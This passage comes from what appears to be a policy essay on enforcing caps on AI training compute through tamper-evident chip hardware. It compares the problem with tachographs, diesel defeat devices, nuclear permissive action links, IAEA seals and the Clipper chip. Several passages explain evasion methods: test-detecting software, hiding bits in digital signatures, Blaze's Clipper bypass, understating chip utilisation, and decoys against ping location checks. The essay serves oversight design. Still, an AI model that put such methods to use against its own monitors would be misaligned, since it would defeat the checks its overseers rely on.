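The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) gives the latest EU-wide figures, which cover 2021 and 2022. Inspectors found about 3.03 million offences against the driving-time rules, up from 2.25 million in the previous two years. About 12% (roughly 360,000) concerned the recording equipment, up from 9% (roughly 200,000). But that category combines deliberate manipulation with misuse and faulty equipment.

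Inspectors visited 44% more companies than before, which explains some of the increase in offences, but the rate also rose, from 2.1 to 2.7 offences for every 100 working days checked. The number of officers trained to analyse digital records fell from about 20,000 to 17,000, and the number of machines for reading those records fell by more than a third. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)405* (2024) concludes that enforcement and compliance improved overall, but these figures make it hard to be confident that they did.

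Recent cases suggest that drivers still use the old methods. Transport Online's *Ernstige tachograaffraude bij transportcontrole Den Haag* (2026) reports that inspectors in The Hague caught a truck driver using someone else's card in October 2026. In November Danish police fined a driver 108,000 kroner, about €14,500, for an illegal tachograph and sixteen trips without a card, according to Transport Online's *Illegale tachograaf en zestien ritten zonder chauffeurskaart kosten chauffeur 14.500 euro* (2026). The Leader's *Two drivers arrested over tampered tachograph on AP-7 near Cartagena* (2026) reports that Spanish police arrested two drivers the same month on suspicion of falsifying records. Typical British fines in 1998 were £50 for driving too long and £200 for falsifying a chart.

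The EU has also begun requiring owners to retrofit trucks already in use. Owners of trucks on international routes had to replace paper and early digital units by the end of 2024, and first-version smart tachographs by 18 August 2025, according to EU Reporter. Since 1 July 2026 the rules have also covered vans of more than 2.5 tonnes that carry goods across borders, according to the European Labour Authority's *Driving and rest rules and compulsory tachographs apply to light commercial vehicles*. Before that deadline, Ireland's Road Safety Authority warned in *Smart tachograph 2 (LCVs)* that late bookings could mean long waits at approved workshops. A regulator who wanted to retrofit AI chips would similarly have to train enough trusted technicians before setting a deadline.

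National differences have been harder to fix. When trucks still used paper charts, an Italian driver who normally left the chart out would put one in before crossing the Alps, while a German driver going south would take his out. Germany can now prosecute a visiting driver who lacks satisfactory records for the previous week in Italy. *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers countries' power to punish tachograph offences committed abroad. Such prosecutions work because the truck brings its records across the border, but a developer who trains a model in a country with lax inspections can leave the chips there and take only the model elsewhere.

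### Diesel engines

Both manufacturers and owners have tried to circumvent emissions controls on diesel engines. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the pattern of an official laboratory test and ran the full emissions controls only then. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving cars with measuring equipment attached to the exhaust, and American regulators announced the violation in 2015.

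Like Volkswagen, the engine maker Cummins put illegal software on vehicles, in its case more than 600,000 Ram pickup trucks. The settlement included a record penalty under the Clean Air Act, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. Google and other companies design AI chips for their own use, so a chip maker could also have a reason to build in a way around the rule. Inspectors would need to test those chips during ordinary work as well as in an official test, using measurements that don't depend on the maker's software.

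Owners have removed emissions controls that worked as intended, some to avoid maintenance costs and others to get more power or better fuel economy. They can replace the exhaust filters with an empty pipe and install software called a delete tune, which also keeps the warning light off. The EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) estimates that owners removed the controls from more than 550,000 pickups in about a decade, or roughly 15% of the American diesel pickups originally certified with them. The extra pollution equaled that of more than 9 million additional compliant pickups.

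The EPA took its figure from the sales records of 26 companies and assumed that each delete tune went onto one truck. That was reasonable because the sellers' copy protection usually required customers to give a vehicle's identification number to unlock the software. The EPA stresses that the figure isn't a nationwide estimate. It covers only the companies the agency investigated and only trucks whose owners had completely removed or disabled the emissions controls, so the true number could well be higher. DieselNet (2020) describes the report as apparently the first attempt anywhere to measure such tampering. Green Car Reports' *Illegal emissions tampering on diesel trucks is rampant* points out that the harm within the United States could exceed that of Volkswagen's cheating.

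Some diesel engines use a fluid to clean their exhaust and lose power if it runs out, so they penalise a violation as well as recording it, much like an AI chip that slows down without a licence. In July 2026 the EPA proposed to end these power cuts, which Wolfe (2026) describes as troublesome in *EPA finally unveils relaxed NOx rule*. Environmental groups objected in NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026) that if only 2% of heavy road vehicles went without the fluid, total nitrogen oxide emissions from such vehicles could rise by as much as 38% between 2027 and 2055. This estimate comes from the opponents' own model, but it gives an idea of how much pollution a few uncontrolled engines could add. The rule was still not final in mid-November, according to Clark (2026) in *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx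 rule changes*. Chip owners would probably lobby for similar relief if a device often slowed their chips by mistake.

Penalties can also weaken. Troy Lake, who owned a Colorado repair shop, pleaded guilty in December 2024 to disabling the diagnostic systems on at least 344 heavy commercial trucks, as The Autopian reports. He served seven months in prison before President Trump pardoned him in November 2025, according to SlashGear's *DOJ Eliminates Federal Charges For Two Popular Diesel Engine Mods*. In January 2026 the Justice Department said it would stop bringing criminal cases over tampering with these systems, though E&E News' *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions ‘defeat devices’* notes that civil penalties remain possible. The department argued in part that the law required vehicles to comply when sold, and that later changes to the devices shouldn't be a crime. A law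 on AI chips would need to say plainly that the owner's duty continues after the sale.

### The six questions

| Question | Tachograph | Emissions controls | Operation counter on an AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who possesses it? | Drivers and haulage companies | Vehicle owners | Developers and cloud companies |
| Secret or conduct? | Conduct: limits on driving time | Conduct: limits on pollution | Conduct: a cap or a duty to report |
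| Does one break spread? | Yes, but someone has to fit a device to each truck | Yes, as software that sellers lock to one vehicle | Quickly if the flaw is in software, slowly if each chip needs physical work |
| Continuing supply? | Driver cards, which owners can borrow or replace | Exhaust fluid, which a tampered truck doesn't need | Licences, if the chip requires them |
| Independent record? | Tolls, cameras, satellite positions and delivery notes | Exhaust measurements and sellers' records | Electricity bills, chip sales and customers' contracts |
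| Can penalties reach the owner? | Usually, though less easily abroad | Yes, but governments may choose not to prosecute | Companies yes, states often not |

### Counting hours and counting operations

A duty to report computing is more like a limit on driving hours than like copy protection. Driving a truck and training a model are both legal, and the offence is doing too much of either or misreporting how much was done. Copy protection on a film fails once one person posts a clean copy, but a haulage company that hides excess driving has to falsify its records each day, and an inspector might notice any of the false entries. A developer hiding a large training run would also have to keep thousands of counters consistent with one another for weeks.

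A tamper-evident enclosure may be enough for a recorder, because most of the useful checking is done outside the device, by comparing its data with records that other people keep.

Those comparisons are less precise for chips. The distance between Dundee and Southampton doesn't depend on how the truck travels, so a tachograph record that is 20% too low stands out. Electricity use is a much rougher check on computation. Suppose honest data centres run their chips at between 30% and 50% of their theoretical speed while drawing similar power. An owner running at 50% could report 30% and look merely inefficient, which would hide two-fifths of the work. Inspectors would notice a tenfold understatement but could easily miss that one.

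Electricity companies in South Africa have a similar problem with prepaid meters. They compare the supply to a group of perhaps 30 houses with the amount those households have bought. A discrepancy helps investigators decide where to look but doesn't prove theft, because customers hoard credit and staff misreport the dates of their meter readings. A mismatch between a data centre's counters and its power use would likewise be most useful as a reason to send inspectors.

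The comparison between AI chips and tachographs is weakest when it comes to roadside checks. Trucks have to use public roads, where police can stop them without warning, measure their speed and read their number plates. European officers checked more than 3.7 million drivers at the roadside in 2021 and 2022. An AI chip stays in a private building, and nobody outside can see what it is calculating.

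Inspectors of AI chips would therefore have to rely on visits to the premises. In Europe, office inspections found 3.81 offences for every 100 working days checked, compared with 2.11 at the roadside, and the European Commission concludes that they are more efficient. Some of the gap may arise because inspectors choose companies they already suspect. Office inspections also use evidence from the road. Dutch inspectors, for example, compare drivers' hours with delivery notes signed by customers who saw the truck arrive. A developer training its own model has no such customer, so the inspector would depend more on the chip's counters and on suppliers of electricity and equipment.

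European inspectors visited about 84,000 transport companies in two years. Chip regulators would have far fewer sites to watch and could keep a permanent inspector at some of them, but they would need a much higher success rate. Road safety can improve even if 5–10% of drivers remain persistent offenders, because each adds only a little to the danger. If ten developers could train the most capable models, a single persistent offender, or 10% of the group, would be enough to defeat the cap.

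## Devices that bind a state or a military custodian

When the persistent offender is a government, no police force can search its data centres. Armed forces and treaty negotiators have dealt with this problem since the early Cold War. They have put coded locks on nuclear weapons stationed with allies, restricted the weapons they supply to other countries, and installed seals and sensors in plants that the inspected state controls.

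### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

Around 1960, American inspectors found allied aircraft on runways in Germany and Turkey, loaded with American nuclear bombs and ready to take off with foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry in Germany planned to shoot the pilot if the plane tried to leave without permission. Harold Agnew, a nuclear weapons scientist on the visit, told him to shoot the bomb instead. *Nuclear Command and Control*, another chapter of Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering* (2020), gives this account. The United States owned the bombs, but its allies controlled the airfields and might one day have wanted to use the bombs in wars of their own.

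The remedy was the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that stops anyone without the right number from arming the weapon. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy ordered PALs for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would fire them. Anderson presents this as a response to the Cuban missile crisis, but Kennedy's order is dated 6 June 1962, four months before the crisis began. An attached memo by Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, lists four aims for such a lock, in order of technical difficulty:

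1. Stop one mentally ill person from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Stop American or allied forces from using weapons without permission during a crisis or in combat.
4. Make weapons useless to an organised group or foreign power that seizes them.

Wiesner thought existing safeguards partly achieved the first aim. Nobody could yet achieve the fourth, which needed a weapon that would destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock. Kennedy ordered the imperfect locks anyway, along with urgent research into better ones. Governments could do the same with AI chips, using tamper-evident enclosures for the purposes they suit while engineers work on protection that can withstand attack by a state.

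Many early locks took a four-digit code. A thief who could try one code every ten seconds would get through all 10,000 in about 28 hours. At the same rate, the 12-digit codes of later PALs would take more than 300,000 years, and these PALs also disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. Cutting around the lock then became a better attack than guessing the code, so designers buried the lock deep inside the weapon and added mechanisms that ruin the weapon if someone tampers with it. The better locks spread slowly, and about twenty years after development began, roughly half of the American warheads in Europe still had four-digit locks.

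Engineers tested a control device for airborne command posts and found that chip fragments a millimetre across survived the explosion meant to destroy it. They rewrote the software to split each key into two parts and store them more than a millimetre apart. The president's command case, known as the football, is thick partly because a shaped explosive charge can send a jet through it at 8,000 metres a second. At that speed, each extra centimetre gives the alarm circuit about 1.25 microseconds more to erase the codes. Explosives are less of a threat to AI chip controls, because an owner who wants working chips can't blow them up.

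### Time for the guards to arrive

*Nuclear Command and Control* quotes a very ambitious target for modern PALs: someone with the weapon, a set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory should still be unable to detonate it without the code. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) more cautiously describes PALs as devices that delay deliberate unauthorised use, and puts procedures and physical security alongside them.

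The value of a lock that only delays a thief depends on how quickly someone can recover what was stolen. If a group that has seized a bomb needs 12 hours to defeat the lock, the lock is good enough when soldiers can retake the bomb in three hours, but useless when they need three days. Guards also make the bomb harder to seize in the first place.

At Incirlik, a Turkish air base where the United States has kept nuclear bombs, the lock was one of several protections. In the Los Angeles Times' *How a stockpile of America's nuclear weapons got tangled up* (2016), the weapons expert Hans Kristensen estimated that about 130 people were there solely to defend the bombs, in a zone with double fences and motion detectors. The Congressional Research Service says the bombs were in underground vaults inside aircraft shelters and would be difficult to move without proper equipment. According to The War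 Zone's *U.S. Reviewing Options For Pulling Nuclear Bombs Out Of Turkey*, handlers also had a separate code to disable a bomb, and no aircraft based in Turkey could deliver one.

The host still had a lot of power over the site. During the attempted coup of July 2016, the Turkish authorities cut off the base's outside electricity and then arrested its Turkish commander. War on the Rocks' *Are Nuclear Weapons Stored in Turkey Under Threat?* explains that a base like this would lock down and deploy extra guards during a coup. The American guards could probably have held off a mob or a small rebel unit, but against the whole Turkish army they would mainly have provided time to disable the bombs.

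A chip regulator would have no troops in a foreign data centre. If a state began cutting open enclosures, other governments might take months to agree on a response, and the enclosures would need to hold unaided until then. But chip enclosures could tolerate a higher failure rate than PALs. PAL designers assume that a hostile government would sacrifice several stolen bombs to get one that works, so even rare failures are unacceptable. A single unlocked AI chip, however, is almost useless for a large training run. An enclosure that failed on one chip in a hundred would still enforce a cap quite well, provided that the failure didn't show the owner how to open the rest.

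### Who has the code

Officers could weaken these controls without touching the hardware. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command kept the authorisation codes for its Minuteman missiles at 00000000 until 1977. Others dispute which code this was. Whichever code it was, an operator allowed to manage its own chip licences could weaken chip controls in a similar way.

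In NATO, an American unit keeps custody of the weapons that allies would deliver. The Department of Defense manual describes two separate chains of command. NATO commanders give the allied unit its orders, while American commanders authorise the custodians to hand over the weapon. The custodians transfer it only when a valid order has come through both chains. A chip licence could similarly require approval from two governments, though either could then stop the chips by doing nothing.

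Military planners also worried that an attack might kill everyone authorised to release the codes. One solution is secret sharing, which Blakley and Shamir invented independently in 1979. Suppose any two ministers, or any three generals, should be able to recover a code. The designer marks the code as a point on a vertical axis, draws a random line through it, and gives each minister a different point on the line. Two ministers can use their points to find the line and see where it crosses the axis, but one minister alone learns nothing about the code. The designer then draws a random plane containing the line and gives each general a point on the plane. Three generals, or two generals and one minister, can work out the plane and find the code where it crosses the axis.

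FlexHEG would apply a similar rule to software updates. Secret sharing could extend the rule to licences, so that any three of five governments could issue one. Ansari notes that nobody has built a prototype of such shared control for AI training, and that its designers would have to decide what happens when a party doesn't respond.

### Weapons supplied to other countries

A country that exports a weapon loses possession of it. The US Defense Department therefore has weapons developers plan anti-tamper measures for their most sensitive technology, to slow down anyone who buys or captures a weapon and takes it apart. Because these measures protect a secret, they are a better precedent for guarding model weights than for enforcing a training cap.

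Limits in satellite-navigation receivers are closer to a conduct rule. Export rules put tighter controls on airborne receivers that work above 600 metres a second, more than twice the speed of an airliner, to keep them out of other countries' missiles. An older limit combined a speed of 1,000 knots (about 515 metres a second) with an altitude of 18 kilometres. Manufacturers programmed ordinary receivers to stop giving a position beyond such limits so that they could sell them freely. Some receivers cut out when they exceeded either limit alone, a nuisance for people flying weather balloons, which rise slowly but can go above 30 kilometres. The satellites broadcast their civilian signals to everyone, so a country with good engineers can build a receiver without the limit.

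The HIMARS rocket launchers that the United States sent to Ukraine in 2022 are the most direct example. In December of that year, The Wall Street Journal reported that the United States had secretly modified them so that they couldn't fire long-range missiles into Russia. Ukraine had received 20 of the launchers, with rockets that could reach almost 50 miles, according to the opening of the Journal's report, reproduced in AllSides' *U.S. Altered Himars Rocket Launchers to Keep Ukraine From Firing Missiles* (2022). The missiles Ukraine wanted could reach nearly 200 miles, according to The War Zone's *Ukrainian HIMARS Can't Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles*.

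The evidence for the modification comes from unnamed officials. The German broadcaster DW explains that the modification would have blocked the missiles even if Ukraine had bought them elsewhere, and quotes an analyst who thought the United States could reverse it. Washington later changed its policy, and *Ukraine fires US-made longer-range missiles into Russia for first time* (Arhirova and Novikov, 2024) reported the first such strike in November 2024.

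Ukraine had possession of the launchers and would have gained militarily if the restriction had failed. But it needed American rockets and spare parts every week, so it had good reason not to tamper with them. Few AI chip owners would depend on a rule-setter that much. Even Ukraine is developing a launcher that would not need American permission, according to Axe (2026) in *Ukraine built its own HIMARS. Its rockets fly nearly twice as far*. A state that dislikes the restrictions on imported AI chips has a similar reason to make its own chips. Ansari cites a game-theory model in which overly strict export controls speed up a rival's domestic industry.

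### Seals and cameras

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons, through a system known as safeguards. Its inspectors compare a plant's records with the material on site, take environmental samples and study satellite images. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras in a building that the inspected state controls.

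The agency's traditional metal seal is a small cap that closes over the ends of a wire. Before issuing one, staff record the unique marks on its inner surface. An inspector later cuts the wire, fits a new seal and sends the old one to headquarters, where staff compare the marks and look for signs that someone has opened or replaced it. The seal can reveal tampering but not prevent it, since anyone with pliers can cut the wire.

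Petrie and Aarne think this equipment would be fairly simple to adapt for AI chips, particularly since data centres usually have cameras already. In the extreme case, the secure enclosure could be the whole data centre. That would avoid the need for a wall around every chip, but technicians go in and out of a data centre all day, and a camera would have to distinguish someone replacing a failed chip from someone altering a working one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that each device also log when it was switched off. The owner would have to explain the gaps, because an owner would probably switch a chip off before tampering with it.

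### The host and the inspector

Monitoring equipment in another state's building has to satisfy both the inspector and the host, who distrust each other. The inspector needs to know that the device's readings are accurate, even though the host controls the power, the staff and the door locks. The host needs to know that the device reveals only what the two sides agreed to share, even though the inspector may have built it. Measures that reassure one side often worry the other. If the device is sealed, the host may suspect that it contains a hidden transmitter, but if the host is allowed to open it, the inspector may suspect that the host has altered the readings.

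American designers faced this problem with seismic sensors for monitoring a ban on nuclear tests. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes their plan to put each sensor in a steel tube, lower it into a drill hole on the other country's test site and fill the hole with concrete. If anyone tried to dig the sensor out, it would record the vibrations. It would also sign its readings digitally. A signature doesn't hide the data, so the host could read everything that left the site.

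The designers still had to decide who should hold the signing key. A country caught by its own sensor could claim that the official holding the key had defected and forged the message. The designers therefore had the device generate its key internally after both sides had sealed it, so that no official ever had a copy. Keys that a manufacturer fuses into an AI chip, as Nvidia does, would not meet this standard, because a foreign state could suspect the manufacturer's government of keeping copies.

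A signature can carry a secret message. During the Carter administration, the United States considered moving 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos, so that a Soviet first strike would have to hit all 1,000. A Soviet sensor in each silo would report a single bit, missile or no missile, to prove that there were only 100 missiles. The Americans would relay the reports without revealing which silos they came from. But ten bits hidden in a signature would be enough to identify the silo, because ten bits can represent 1,024 different values.

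Some signature methods leave room for those bits because the signer picks a random number each time, and different numbers give different valid signatures. A rigged sensor could keep trying numbers until ten agreed bit positions in the signature encoded the silo's number, which would take about 1,000 attempts. The message would still look normal. A signature method without random choices prevents this because it gives only one valid signature for each message.

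The same trick could leak secrets from an AI data centre. Ten bits per attestation would be far too few to steal a model, but 26 attestations could carry a 256-bit encryption key. The owner would therefore want a signature method without random choices, even if the only approved message was that a training run had stayed below the cap.

The silo sensor was a simple case of what arms-control engineers call an information barrier, which lets only an agreed answer out of a measuring instrument. Radiation from a warhead can reveal its design, so the host can't let an inspector see the full measurement. Instead, the detector compares the measurement with agreed criteria inside a closed box and lights a green or red lamp. Testing the box on unclassified sources, including some that should fail, helps the inspector check that the lamp doesn't turn green for everything. Inspectors could test an operation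 counter similarly by running a job of known size, chosen on the spot so the device can't recognise it.

### Joint design, random samples and inspection after use

Aarne and Petrie propose that rival states design the device together and justify each choice to one another, so that a choice with no good explanation would arouse suspicion. They mention the long-standing speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They consider joint design most important for the enclosure, because engineers have better methods for checking a processor's logic than for checking a physical barrier.

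If the states can't work together, two blocs could each make a guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the processors disagreed. Each bloc could also make an enclosure, one inside the other. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the overhead from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. Alternatively, each bloc could make the enclosures for its rival's chips, since it has the best reason to make them hard to open. This arrangement wouldn't extend to the processors, because the maker could hide a flaw that let it restrict the rival's chips unexpectedly.

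Both sides also need to check that the factory followed the design. For the seismic sensors, one proposal was that one side would build several and the other would choose some to take apart, much as in Aumann and Lindell's protocols. For chips, Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random one in a thousand. If a share *p* of devices goes for testing and an attacker has slipped in *n* bad ones, the chance that at least one reaches the testers is:

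chance = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 1,000 bad chips, the chance of sampling at least one is 63%. (Aarne and Petrie's footnote gives this formula as the chance of sampling none, but their result is correct for sampling at least one.) The testers still have to recognise the flaw. Aarne and Petrie would reserve the most expensive imaging for some of the sampled chips. If one in ten were imaged this way, and nothing else could reveal the flaw, the chance of finding it would fall to about 10%.

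They also want guards and cameras at the factories, independent testing, and random allocation of finished devices to customers, and they describe these layers as largely independent. The US Air Force also had layers of checks in 2007, when it mistakenly flew six live nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana and didn't notice they were missing for 36 hours. Several groups should have checked the missiles, but each skipped its check or did it badly. Five independent checks that each miss one error in ten would together miss one in 100,000, but people are less careful when they expect a colleague to catch the error, so the real miss rate can be much higher.

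Inspecting a device after use is hard because it may hold secrets. An inspector may want to take a used detector to a laboratory, but the host won't let equipment that has measured a warhead leave the country. A company could object in the same way to the removal of a guarantee processor that has handled its model. One compromise would be to copy the signed logs, erase the memory in front of both sides, and then take the enclosure apart on the premises. Inspectors could still see any physical changes, but the erasure would have removed any software hidden in the memory.

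### The six questions

| Question | PAL on a bomb kept with an ally | Modified rocket launcher | Safeguards seal or camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who possesses it? | American guards, on the ally's territory | The army that received it | The inspected state |
| Secret or conduct? | Conduct: no use without permission | Conduct: no long-range missiles | Conduct: no diversion of material |
| Does one break spread? | A stolen code opens one batch, but a design flaw could affect them all | Probably, if every launcher has the same change | Yes, but someone has to repeat the work on each seal |
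| Continuing supply? | Only the code, at the moment of use | Rockets and spare parts | Foreign fuel and technology, if the state needs them |
| Independent record? | Guards and surprise inspections | Launches and impacts are hard to hide | Material accounts, environmental samples and satellite images |
| Can penalties reach the holder? | Officers yes, the allied government only through diplomacy | Yes, the supplier can stop deliveries | Only if other governments act |

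An AI treaty would resemble nuclear safeguards with respect to possession and penalties, but its independent records would be weaker. Ansari points out that border detectors can find nuclear material because it is radioactive, while a smuggled chip emits no radiation that would reveal it.

### Would evidence of tampering be enough?

Ansari recommends that chip agreements copy the IAEA and rely on tamper evidence, partly because even a state would struggle to alter thousands of chips. Another reason is that many states would refuse to let foreigners disable their AI chips. The IAEA likewise works with the consent of its members and has no power to switch off their reactors.

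But evidence doesn't stop an adversary that acts openly. North Korea removed the IAEA's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled its inspectors in December 2002. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The seals and cameras had given other governments almost four years' warning, but those governments failed to prevent the test.

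Whether a warning is useful depends on how long the forbidden activity takes. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of 8 kilograms of plutonium, about enough for a bomb, within roughly a month if the material is ready for use in one. For AI, suppose a state has 100,000 chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take:

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

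Inspectors who came every three months could arrive after the run had finished. If every chip had to report daily, other governments would know about it within a day or two and have about four weeks to act. Without those daily reports, the seals would not be much use.

The other governments also need a response that hurts. Aarne and Petrie accept that a state could stop providing verification at any time, and that some form of retaliation would have to discourage it. In a mutual cap, the simplest retaliation is for the rival to resume its own large training runs. Take the earlier example, in which a state values each month at 4 if it alone exceeds the cap, 3 if both states keep to it and 2 if both exceed it. Keeping to the cap for a year is worth 36. If the rival responds after *t* months, breaking it is worth:

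4*t* + 2(12 − *t*) = 24 + 2*t*

A state therefore gains from breaking the cap only if the rival takes more than six months to respond. With daily reports, evidence would be enough to deter a rational state in this example.

The result would change if a short lead gave the first state a lasting advantage. A model trained in the first month might speed up that state's later research so much that its rival never caught up, and the state would keep getting 4 instead of falling back to 2. Inspectors also can't be sure of recovering every copy of a model, whereas they can put seized plutonium back under guard. If the lead could last, the other side would need an enclosure that disables the chips before the training run can finish.

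That enclosure would still cover only the chips inside it. A state planning to leave the agreement could collect unprotected chips beforehand or make its own. Aarne and Petrie say that an agreement could do without a chip registry only if its devices were perfectly tamper-proof and could block every violation, and if other chips were not a concern. They think this is very unlikely at the start. Even an agreement with tamper-responsive enclosures would therefore need much of the safeguards system, including the registry, the inspections and a credible threat of retaliation.

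Tamper evidence is the better standard for a first agreement, provided the chips report often and a rival could catch up after a violation. It would be a poor standard for capping training that could give one side a decisive lead within weeks. A state worried about such a lead would have to ask for tamper-responsive hardware and accept, in return, a device that could destroy its own chips.

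## Why the constrained owner must also be able to trust the device

A state that accepts tamper-responsive hardware will want to know exactly what could make the device destroy its chips and what information the device reports. A company that imports AI chips will have similar concerns. Supporters of flexHEG hope one device can satisfy both the owner and whoever imposes the rule, by protecting the owner's secrets from thieves while enforcing the rule on the owner. The American government promoted a device like this in 1993, but hardly anyone outside the government wanted it.

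### An encryptor with a spare key

The Clipper chip encrypted telephone calls, using a new key for each call and a strong algorithm that the NSA had designed and kept secret. Each chip also had its own permanent key, and two federal agencies each held half of a copy. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data containing the call's key, encrypted under the permanent key. Police with authority to tap the line could obtain both halves, decrypt the call's key and listen. To stop owners from leaving the block out, the receiving chip refused to decrypt a call without a valid block.

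Security experts and privacy advocates argued that the government's access would weaken the encryption and give criminals something to exploit, according to *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of tracking AI chips by a campaign group, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Buyers couldn't check the algorithm because it was classified. Foreigners had little reason to buy a phone that American officials could tap, and Americans could get encryption software that gave the government no key. The scheme was voluntary, so people could buy something else, and the government eventually gave it up.

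In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that owners could use the encryption at full strength without giving the government access. The receiving chip checked the block of data with a 16-bit checksum, so about one random block in 65,536 would pass. A user could try random blocks on their own chip until it accepted one, then send that block with the message. Police who opened the block would find a meaningless key.

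Blaze's method let an owner defeat the government's access without losing the protection, even though both were on the same chip. Anyone who hopes that owners will maintain a constraint because they value what comes with it has to make the two hard to separate.

### China's complaint about the H20

Nvidia designed the H20, which has less computing power than its best chips, to be sold in China under American export rules. In July 2025 China's cyber regulator summoned the company over what it called "serious security issues". *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reproduces the regulator's claim that American AI experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown functions in Nvidia's chips. The regulator's announcement gave little detail.

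Nvidia denied having built kill switches or backdoors into its chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* suggests that the Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress that May, helped cause the alarm. American researchers had published designs for both functions, including Petrie's expiring licences, but publishing a design doesn't put it into a product. China was also trying to replace foreign chips with its own, so the accusation could be useful to China even if it was false.

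The denial was probably true, but a Chinese buyer had no good way to check it. Nvidia designs the chips and signs their firmware, so even a buyer who took an H20 apart in July and found nothing suspicious could have received a shutdown function in an August update. According to Transformer, Nvidia regarded fears of backdoors and tracking as one commercial problem because both made overseas customers less willing to trust its products.

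### What the Chip Security Act promises

The bill's supporters have tried to answer such fears in its text. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes a clause from the 2025 version that bars anyone from interpreting the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside an approved area.) The group says the bill therefore forbids kill switches, but the quoted words establish only that the Act doesn't require them. A manufacturer could still add one, and a later Congress could still demand it.

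Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year, Newsroom America reports. Under that bill, advanced chips would need a licence to operate, and the licence would be checked before a chip could connect. A foreign company that buys chips relying on the current clause could find that a very different law applies to its next order.

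In the same interview, Foster contradicted the industry's main technical objection. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment, and Foster has an interest in the bill's success. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund also quotes Nvidia as saying that software for verifying location is technically feasible to develop. The association's objection is more plausible if it concerns scale, since a demonstration on a few chips doesn't show how often a worldwide system would raise false alarms.

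Congress had not passed the bill by 3 December 2026, when The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling into China* (2026) listed it among measures with bipartisan support. It could still become law as part of the annual defence bill, whose final text Rehman expected that month. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, wanted the defence bill to include restrictions that keep advanced technology from China. The original Chip Security Act would have taken effect 180 days after it became law. The version a House committee approved in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement.

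In 2025 Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he conceded to a Senate committee that smugglers had brought computers with Nvidia chips into China, but denied that the company had knowingly diverted any.

### Measuring distance with a clock

Of the methods the bill would allow, location checks by ping would affect the chips themselves the most. No signal travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer a server sets an upper limit on the distance between them:

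maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur sends a message to a chip and gets a reply after 4 milliseconds. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. It can't be in China, which is well over 1,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur. Light is slower in a glass fibre, at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so the chip is probably within 400 kilometres. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the method can place a chip to within about 50 miles, or 80 kilometres. Over fibre, that would require a reply within 0.8 milliseconds, so each major data centre would need a server nearby.

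Delays can only make a chip look further away than it is, so an owner who has moved a chip abroad can't fool the server by slowing the reply. They would need a decoy with the chip's key, and fingerprinting each chip's physical quirks is one proposed defence against decoys. But an honest owner with a bad connection may look like a smuggler. Repeating the test helps, because the server can keep only the fastest reply. If one ping in ten arrives too late and the delays are independent, all ten pings in a test would be late only once in ten billion tests. But delays aren't always independent. Congestion can last for hours, and a power failure stops every chip in the building from replying.

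Transformer reports an estimate that the system would need 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The firmware update might cost less than $1 million. These sums are small compared with the $5–7 billion worth of chips that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says were smuggled to China in 2024, but they leave out the cost of investigating alarms.

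*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious. It judges methods by their verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and prefers a central ping system, with physical inspections to follow up leads. It expects this combination to make smuggling more expensive at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but warns that the limitations of location checks have received too little attention.

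CSET and the campaign group disagree about who should run the system. The campaign group wants chip companies to receive the location data and tell the government only when they have credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That would limit government surveillance, but the group also argues that companies profit from every chip sold, wherever it ends up, and quotes a White House adviser who said they turned a blind eye to smuggling for that reason. This profit motive is a good argument for CSET's recommendation that a third party certified by the Commerce Department operate the servers. A Malaysian data centre might still not consider that operator neutral, because the American government would have certified it.

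### How an optional tool became compulsory

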